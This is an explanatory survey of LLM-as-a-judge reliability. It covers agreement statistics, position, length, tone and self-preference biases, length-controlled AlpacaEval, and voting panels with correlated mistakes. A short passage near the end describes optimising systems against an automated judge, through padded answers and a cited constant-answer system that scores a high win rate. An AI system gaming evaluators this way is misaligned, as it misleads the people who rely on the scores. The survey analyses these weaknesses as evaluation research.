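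Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If chance agreement is one third, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.77, not 0.5. Ties probably explain the rest, since the paper's raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while its kappa appears to include them. With ties counted, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 would correspond to about 67% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. So about half of Gemini's drop from raw agreement to kappa comes from including ties, and half from correcting for chance.

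The gap between raw agreement and kappa is small on RewardBench simply because most judges got over 90% of the pairs right. With two equally common labels, the gap equals the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with the label.

LLM judges with a kappa between 0.4 and 0.5 on MT-Bench agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, since two people reach only about 0.45 on the first turn and 0.50 on the second. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models became much better at spotting the correct answer, with kappa on JudgeBench rising from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. They became hardly any better at predicting what the MT-Bench labellers liked, with kappa going from 0.451 to 0.451 to 0.457.

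Judge rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, Minimax M2.7 rose 12, and 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between some pair of benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three. Some of this movement is noise. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average, which is smaller than the sampling error, so a rank of 8 or 14 there means little. But Llama's 0.283 on JudgeBench is too far below Claude's 0.875 to be due to chance.

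Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or limited it where they could, to keep the judges comparable, so these results apply to judges that answer without long reasoning. Some of the newer models would probably do better on JudgeBench with reasoning on, because it helps judges a lot in maths and coding.

### Judges that repeat the same mistake

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can look reliable. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same comparisons and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench.

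Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but also the most biased by position. Across comparisons shown in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and favoured one position 62.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a percentage point of an even split, so position bias can differ greatly even between models from the same family.

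A judge can be repeatable and still be swayed by the order of the answers, since one that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Position mattered more on harder questions. On average, swapping the answers changed a judge's verdict on 10% of MT-Bench comparisons and 17% of JudgeBench comparisons. For GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

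The high repeatability also depends on running the judges at temperature 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier left random sampling on and ran three open models three times each on 761 MT-Bench comparisons. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the comparisons.

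Turning sampling off by setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge look more consistent but doesn't make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether judges could tell if summaries were faithful to their source. Qwen's accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 79.4% for a single run with sampling, 79.2% without sampling, and 80.6% for the majority of three sampled runs. For Llama, the three figures were 59.1%, 58.4% and 61.4%. Disagreement between sampled runs is a sign that a judgment is uncertain, and setting the temperature to 0 hides that uncertainty.

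### AlpacaEval and the longer answer

*AlpacaEval* scores a chatbot by its win rate against a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions, as judged by an LLM. The baseline was Davinci003 in the original version and is GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0. Identical answers count as half a win.

Its developers also tested various possible judges on the roughly 650 comparisons that AlpacaFarm used to check its simulator. The table compares some of them with a single crowdworker and a rule that always picks the longer answer.

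| Evaluator | Agreement with human majority | Rank correlation with people, 9 systems | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 1.00 (by definition) | 0.34 |
| GPT-4, Chatbot Arena team's prompt | 65.3% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Davinci003 | 64.1% | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 | 0 |
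| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 with the AlpacaEval prompt matches the majority more often than a crowdworker does. But always picking the longer answer is only 3.5 percentage points behind the crowdworker and 7 behind GPT-4. Assuming 50% chance agreement, the kappas are 0.38 for GPT-4, 0.31 for the crowdworker and 0.24 for the length rule. An agreement rate in the high sixties is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands what it reads, unless it is compared with a simple baseline like this one.

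### How a consistent judge can beat a person

A judge can match a majority more often than a person does while having worse taste than the crowd as a whole. Suppose people split 73 to 27 on every pair, roughly the split that AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers implied. The majority of three people then picks the more popular answer with probability

0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 = 82%

Another person from the same crowd picks the popular answer 73% of the time, and so matches that majority with probability

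0.73 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.18 = 65%

That is very close to the 65.7% in the table. A judge that always picked the popular answer would match the majority 82% of the time. A judge that reliably picked the unpopular answer on a fifth of pairs would still score about 69%, the same as the GPT-4 evaluator and four points above a typical person.

The person loses points when their own opinion differs from other people's, while the judge loses points only where its fixed choice differs from the majority's. A judge that beats a person on this measure is therefore consistent and not too far from the majority, but it could not necessarily replace that person. The 82% is the fairer target for a consistent judge.

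The same thing happens when researchers compare a judge with one person at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did. They point out that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. To see how well a judge could do, they measured how often a labeller agreed with the majority, counting the labeller's own vote as part of it. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the rate was 90% without ties and 81% with them.

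| | Two people | GPT-4 and a person | The majority and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Ties counted | 63% | 66% | 81% |

GPT-4 scores above the human figure in both rows, but with ties counted it scores 15 points lower than a judge with the majority's views would. The last column is probably a little too high, because few people voted on each question and each person's own vote helped determine the majority. The more recent alternative annotator test avoids this by comparing the judge and each annotator with the remaining annotators.

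### When a worse judge gives a better ranking

In the AlpacaEval table, ChatGPT is the worst evaluator at matching individual human verdicts, five points behind a rule that always picks the longer answer. But its ranking of the nine systems is much closer to the human ranking than the rule's is, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.27.

The variance column suggests why. ChatGPT's verdicts vary as much as those of different crowdworkers, which means many of its mistakes are random and largely cancel out in the win rates. The length rule's mistakes all favour whichever system writes more, so they add up. Crowdworkers tend to prefer longer answers, which helps the rule on single comparisons, but they don't necessarily like the system with the longest answers best.

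The judge using the Chatbot Arena team's prompt shows a milder version of the same pattern. It agrees with the majority four points less often than the judge using the AlpacaEval prompt with the same underlying model, yet it has the highest rank correlation in the table. With only nine systems, the difference between 0.97 and 0.98 means nothing, and the AlpacaEval developers advise against using the correlation as the main way to choose a judge. The gap between 0.72 and 0.27 is easier to believe because it has a clear reason.

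### Agreement from task to task

Researchers ask judges to assess more than chat preferences. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items and had 11 models rate them. They named the collection JUDGE-BENCH, which is a different benchmark from the JudgeBench that Norman and colleagues used. The models received the human annotators' instructions, where these were available, and had to answer without an explanation.

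For ratings in categories, GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28, but its results ranged from excellent to worse than chance:

| What the model judges | GPT-4o's κ | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with pairs designed to mislead | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Two properties of replies in conversations about set topics | 0.05 | 0.58 |
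| Safety of medical answers | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The ceiling for a judge is how well one person's ratings agree with the combined ratings of several. GPT-4o reached that ceiling on factual consistency. On conversations about set topics, people largely agreed with each other, but GPT-4o's agreement with them was close to chance. On the safety of chatbot conversations, people hardly agreed with each other, and GPT-4o disagreed with them more than chance would predict (a negative kappa). Some models refused to rate sensitive material, and the researchers filled those gaps with random labels, but random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they can't have made it negative.

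No model was best at every task. Mixtral 8x7B is much weaker than GPT-4o overall, but it scored 0.55 to GPT-4o's 0.34 at judging whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. A judge's score on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that, on rating scales, every model's scores were closer to non-experts' scores than to experts'. They speculate that non-experts, perhaps like the models, rely more on surface features, while experts apply stricter standards. But the expert and non-expert ratings came from different datasets, so differences between the tasks could explain the gap. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, as they do on JudgeBench.

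### When the judge has the right answer

Agreement is much higher when the judge only has to compare an answer with a correct one. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. Three trained annotators scored the same answers, and their average kappa with each other was 0.801.

The researchers first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 judges passed. Because correlation overlooks a judge that always scores too low, they then put each judge in a group with the three annotators and compared kappas:

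z = (judge's average κ with the people − people's average κ with each other) / standard deviation of the people's κ

Of the 36, 23 had a z between −1 and 1, which the paper calls human-like. Another four scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether these four are more reliable than people or just miss the subtleties that people disagree about. As with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a judge can get this result by being consistent, without being especially perceptive.

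Some judges that passed scored almost the same as judges that failed. One failed with a kappa of 0.754 while another passed with 0.753, and the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. The list of judges that passed is still informative because it differs so much from other rankings. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa of all 54 models, at 0.813, while GPT-4o failed with 0.728. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Mixtral 8x22B came last of 21 on JudgeBench, which requires far more ability because the judge has no reference answer and must work out which answer is correct.

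### Clinicians in Rwanda

Expert judgement is harder to replace when there is no reference answer and local knowledge matters. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models and local clinicians answered questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six other clinicians and five LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

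| Who is compared | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the same LLM judge | 0.90 |
| Two different LLM judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| An LLM judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the values aren't directly comparable with those for MT-Bench. In the table, the LLM judges agreed with each other much more than with the clinicians. Agreement among LLM judges is poor evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-3.5 and Claude also agreed with each other more than with people, on 96% of untied votes compared with 83% and 84%.

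A judge counted as close enough to the clinicians on a criterion if it had a 95% probability of being within 0.2 points of their average score. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. Combining the judges, with weights chosen to fit the human scores, raised that only to five. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. Nearly every judge gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians found bias in some answers.

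The clinicians' scores weren't fully independent. Two clinicians rated each answer, and whenever their scores differed by more than one point on a criterion, they discussed the difference with a supervisor until the scores were closer. The 0.32 would probably have been lower without these discussions, and Williams and colleagues describe their human standard as a consensus rather than a sample of individual opinions. Clinicians also rated answers by other clinicians more favourably than the LLM judges did. Some of the disagreement between clinicians and judges may come from the clinicians' biases, though that can't explain why the LLM judges detected almost no demographic bias.

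Agreement in medicine isn't always this low. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.852 between a judge and physicians when both sorted a chatbot's replies to surgical patients into four categories. These figures imply that about 53% agreement would be expected by chance. Four equally common categories would give 25%, so most replies must have fallen into one or two categories. Agreement is still very high after correcting for chance. The judge and the physicians used the same narrow, clearly defined scheme, whereas the Rwandan clinicians rated broad qualities on a five-point scale.

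### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

All these measures treat the human label as the answer a judge should match, but people sometimes disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate and shows that the usual way of checking judges can then favour the wrong judge.

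The problem comes from forcing people to choose. Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic. Three think only "yes" is reasonable, and seven think "yes" and "no" are both defensible. If they have to pick one, and six of the seven undecided people pick "no", the result is four votes for "yes" and six for "no". The official label is "no", so a judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong, even though all ten people would have accepted "yes" and only seven would have accepted "no".

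Guerdan and colleagues write the general case as

O = F(Eθ)

θ is the share of people who hold each possible set of acceptable answers. E adds their mistakes, such as lapses of attention, and F describes how they pick one answer from their set. Researchers observe only O, the final votes. Two populations with quite different views can produce the same votes if they choose differently among the answers they accept. In the example, ten people who split four to six and each accepted only one answer would have given the same result.

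Kappa doesn't solve this, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for people having been forced to choose one answer. An LLM judge may also resolve its doubts differently from people. If it says "yes" whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible, it will disagree with raters who chose "no", even though its answer is acceptable. Another judge may match the raters' votes better only because it resolves doubts the same way they do.

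The researchers tested how much this matters by having five commercial models judge the toxicity of comments. The judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. This was one dataset with yes-or-no ratings, so it is weak evidence about comparisons between chatbots. But the paper lists win rates among the results that forced choices can distort, and chatbot comparisons often involve two good answers to the same request, with no single right verdict.

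One remedy is to have people mark every answer they find reasonable. Another is to add a "maybe" option and firmly tell them to use it whenever both answers would be reasonable. A tie button could serve the same purpose in pairwise comparisons, but MT-Bench's voting page asked people to use it sparingly. Labellers therefore probably picked some winners in its data where they would have been just as happy to call a tie.

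## Length, order and style biases in judges' scores

A judge is biased if its verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. To measure a bias, researchers change that one thing and count how many verdicts change with it. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because many judges are inconsistent even when they see the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract those:

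excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

The researchers gave two older judges and five from 2026 the same pairs of answers, each with one answer known to be better. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 each judge changed when the answers swapped places than when nothing changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, changed 41% of its verdicts with the swap and 4% without it, an excess of 37 points.

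| Judge | Order swapped | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 35 |

Order hardly affects the newer judges, but padding on the better answer and an emotional tone affect them more than they affected GPT-3.5.

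### Order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then had three models judge each pair of answers in both orders. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders on 23.8% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and GPT-4 on 65.0%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so its bias came partly from the label "Assistant A".

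The test was deliberately hard, because both answers came from the same model and even people sometimes couldn't tell which was better. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8% of pairs. Consistency was higher for maths and coding (86%) than for the humanities (36%).

Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Lukassen and colleagues tested old and new judges on the same pairs, so the fall from 37 and 21 to between 1 and 6 is good evidence of progress on ordinary chat questions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also found almost no position bias in five judges from 2024 and 2025, but that test used pairs of identical answers. The 2023 judges also called identical answers a tie, so this result is weak evidence of progress.

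Order still matters on some tasks. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the best judge. These figures count changes to or from a tie and don't subtract how often verdicts change when the order stays the same, so they overstate the effect compared with the table above.

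In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original machine-learning study design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the original when the two designs were shown in one order but not when the order was reversed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, as judged by another model. Opus could usually find the flaw in these cases, but the order still affected its choice.

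A judge can also show little position bias on one task and much more on another. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was within about four points of an even split between positions on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, Haiku chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, for 794 pairs, compared with 68 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Order bias can come back when developers turn a model into a cheaper judge. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and typically cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight, and all showed order bias, with an excess of 8 to 24. The researchers also added a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer, which changed 6 verdicts in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models built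 from it.

### Length

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the original ones, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%).

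Some newer judges are biased against longer answers. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer, GPT-3.5 chose it 13 percentage points more often, while all five 2026 judges chose it slightly less often. When they padded the better answer, the 2026 judges chose it 10 to 19 points less often. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because a judge biased against padding would look more accurate. The judges' instructions were to ignore length, so this counts as a bias here, but many readers would probably dislike the padding too. The study has no human verdicts on these pairs.

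Soumik wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing of substance. Each judge's bias score is the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, but with 50 pairs neither is clearly different from zero. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Length bias varies in size between judges and may also vary in direction, so a correction that suits one judge could make another worse.

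Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, though they used only one prompt and warn against generalising. Small judges still seem the most easily swayed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges on pairs where the worse answer was superficially appealing. They measured a length bias of 54.7% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and about 13% for MiniMax's models. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of MiniMax's.

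### Formatting and tone

Judges can also favour an answer for its formatting. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. This preference is much larger than the length bias for Claude and the Gemini models, and about equal to it for Llama.

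Some of this preference could be reasonable, since formatting can make an answer easier to read. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73% to 97%. With so few pairs, the gap between 57% and 73% could be chance, but the gap between 57% and 97% almost certainly isn't. In 2023, AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators favored lists about as much as its crowdworkers did, so a stronger preference for formatting than people have may be fairly new in LLM judges, though the two tests are too different to be sure.

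Tone has an even larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues used a model's cheerful, sad, angry or fearful rewrites of answers to maths and science questions. One angry version began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Rewriting the better answer this way made the 2026 judges choose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often, compared with 16 points for GPT-3.5. The rewriting could also have made the answers less clear, so the judges may be penalising that as well as the tone.

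The researchers also added invented citations. When the worse answer had one, GPT-3.5 chose it 12 points more often, while the 2026 judges chose it 14 to 36 points less often. The 2026 judges also chose better answers less often when they had such citations, even though the citation didn't affect whether the rest of the answer was right. Marking an answer down for an invented citation isn't obviously a mistake, though, since one of them cited Nelson Mandela as explaining that a bird leaving its nest was a metaphor for autonomy.

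### A judge's own answers

An LLM judge might favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing the win rates that LLM judges and people gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

The 2023 data could not show whether judges are biased toward their own answers. A judge may prefer its own answers because they happen to suit its general tastes, such as a liking for detail, which may differ from people's. A clean test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which the researchers had no easy way to do. They also had too little data to interpret small differences.

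Comparing win rates from two judges can overstate how much a model favours its own answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% against GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large was. Mistral Large also gave three other systems win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo had, so about half of the 13-point difference could come from Mistral Large rating GPT-4 Turbo's answers lower. Both judges ranked the five systems in the same order.

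Later studies keep the answers fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which judges from four families of open models compared answers from the same four families, on 194 instructions and in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures a preference for related models. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with ties counted as half.

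| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The gap between a judge's scores for its own model family and its scores for other families reflects differences in answer quality as well as bias. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, but more than half of that 16-point gap disappears after allowing for the other judges' high ratings of Qwen's answers. Yi's judge favoured its own family as much as Qwen's judge did, but its scores were almost equal (49.7% for Yi and 50.1% for the others) because Yi's answers were weaker.

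Real differences in quality probably don't explain the remaining preference. When Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to the analysis, the effect was just as large, although their two annotators agreed only moderately (κ = 0.48). Familiarity is a more likely explanation, because judges assigned about twice as high a probability to each token of text from their own model family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, but this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

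Not every judge favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found self-preference in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. *UDA* (2025) found that judges' ratings of their own answers differed from other judges' ratings by −38% to +90%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect, and it persisted when judges could see which model had written each answer.

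### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Researchers can sometimes correct for a bias after the judge has given its verdicts. The best-known example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates what a system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the system's answer) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

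Here logistic(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. For system m, baseline b and instruction x, the terms are:

- model term = θₘ − θ_b
- length term = φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s)
- instruction term = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The model term is the system's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this system. The tanh function levels off at 1. It is 0.76 when the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two longer, so extra length soon has little further effect. In the instruction term, γₓ is the instruction's difficulty, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters to each system.

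The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the systems on the leaderboard. They then fit the other values separately for each system, so adding a new system doesn't change existing scores.

To correct the win rate, they remove the length term and average what is left over the 805 instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic(model term + instruction term)

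This is the same as setting the two lengths equal, because tanh(0) = 0. The result still behaves like a win rate. A system compared with itself gets 50%, and if A gets 40% against B, then B gets 60% against A.

Suppose a system has a model term of −0.4, so the judge would slightly prefer the baseline at equal length. Its answers are always one standard deviation longer, φ is 1, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then +0.76, and the uncorrected win rate is

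logistic(−0.4 + 0.76) = logistic(0.36) = 59%

Without the length term it is

logistic(−0.4) = 40%

The system appeared to beat the baseline only because its answers were longer.

The regression estimates φ from whether a system wins more often on instructions where its answer is relatively long. This estimate can be wrong if the system's short answers are bad for some other reason. To test this, the researchers cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters and left the good ones unchanged. The regression attributed the resulting losses to length, which raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to a corrected 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

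### What the correction achieved

Dubois and colleagues asked several systems to be as concise as possible, then to give as much detail as possible, and compared their win rates. Each table cell gives the raw win rate in percent, then the corrected one.

| System | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
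| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, and Mixtral's range almost disappeared. But Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. The correction also raised the win rates of most of these systems. Relative to the win rates, the variation fell from 25% to 10% on average. Some variation should remain, because a very short answer may leave out something useful.

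The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, up 20 places on the leaderboard, and moved a fine-tuned version of Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, down eight. Across 38 systems, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this increase was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

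### What people prefer, and what they would prefer at equal length

People also prefer longer answers, and AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose them 62% of the time. Removing the whole effect of length therefore overcorrects if the aim is to predict people's choices. In the worked case above, suppose length adds 0.3 to people's preference for the system, compared with 0.76 for the judge's, and people otherwise agree with the judge. They would then choose the system's answers logistic(−0.4 + 0.3) = 47.5% of the time, which is between the raw figure of 59% and the corrected figure of 40%.

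Length also isn't always separate from quality. An answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other leaves out, and a reader who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. The regression doesn't distinguish useful length from padding because it uses only the number of characters.

Dubois and colleagues accept that comparing systems at equal length is a simplifying assumption. AlpacaEval's original developers did not correct for length because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues also cite the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena as evidence that the corrected scores match human judgement better.

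This is a reasonable defence of the correction as a practical tool, but Arena users may themselves reward surface features over accuracy, which is why the researchers call their votes only a "silver standard". A higher correlation suggests that length influenced the judge more than it influenced Arena voters, but it can't show that the voters' own preference for longer answers was justified, or that removing the whole effect was better than removing part of it.

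### When developers optimise for the score

A preference for longer answers does little harm until developers start choosing models and prompts by the judge's scores. Careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a judge that relies partly on length will often choose the better answer anyway. But making answers longer takes only one sentence in a prompt, which is much easier than making them more accurate. Developers who try many changes and keep whatever raises the score will therefore end up with longer answers, even if they never meant to exploit the judge. Length then becomes a worse guide to quality than it was in the data used to validate the judge.

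In the worked case, length alone raises a system's score from the 40% it deserves to 59%, which would put it above a system of baseline length that deserves 55%. AlpacaEval's real results follow this pattern. The same GPT-4 Turbo model gained 14 points when asked for more detail. Many of the systems that lost the most from the length correction were open models trained on preferences, as one would expect if their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers, though this doesn't prove that they did so on purpose.

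Correcting for length removes only one way to raise the score. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a system that gave the same answer to every instruction. Researchers can add terms to the regression for lists or other formatting, as Dubois and colleagues suggest, but they first have to identify and measure the feature developers are exploiting.

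### Panels of several judges

Another possible remedy is to have several judges vote. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. But judges often make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measures how much this matters. Its researchers sampled several verdicts from the same judge and estimated the correlation ρ between the votes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen 3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's. They then let the chance of a correct vote vary from question to question, following a beta distribution with an average of p and with parameters

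α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

A high ρ means that nearly all votes are right on some questions and nearly all are wrong on others. For judges that are right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Votes | Independent mistakes | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

With ρ at 0.7, five votes take five times as much compute as one and add about half a point. The formula's typical error on real panels was 0.8 points on one benchmark and 0.4 on another, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for predictions that assumed independence. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, though voting helps little when a judge is wrong more than half the time.

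Mixing models should help more because their training differs, but mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their judges' mistakes were independent. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to change the verdicts of both LLM judges and typed decision models, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. For emotional tone, the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether an LLM judge changed its verdict. A panel will vote unanimously for the wrong verdict if every judge marks down the same angry but correct answer.

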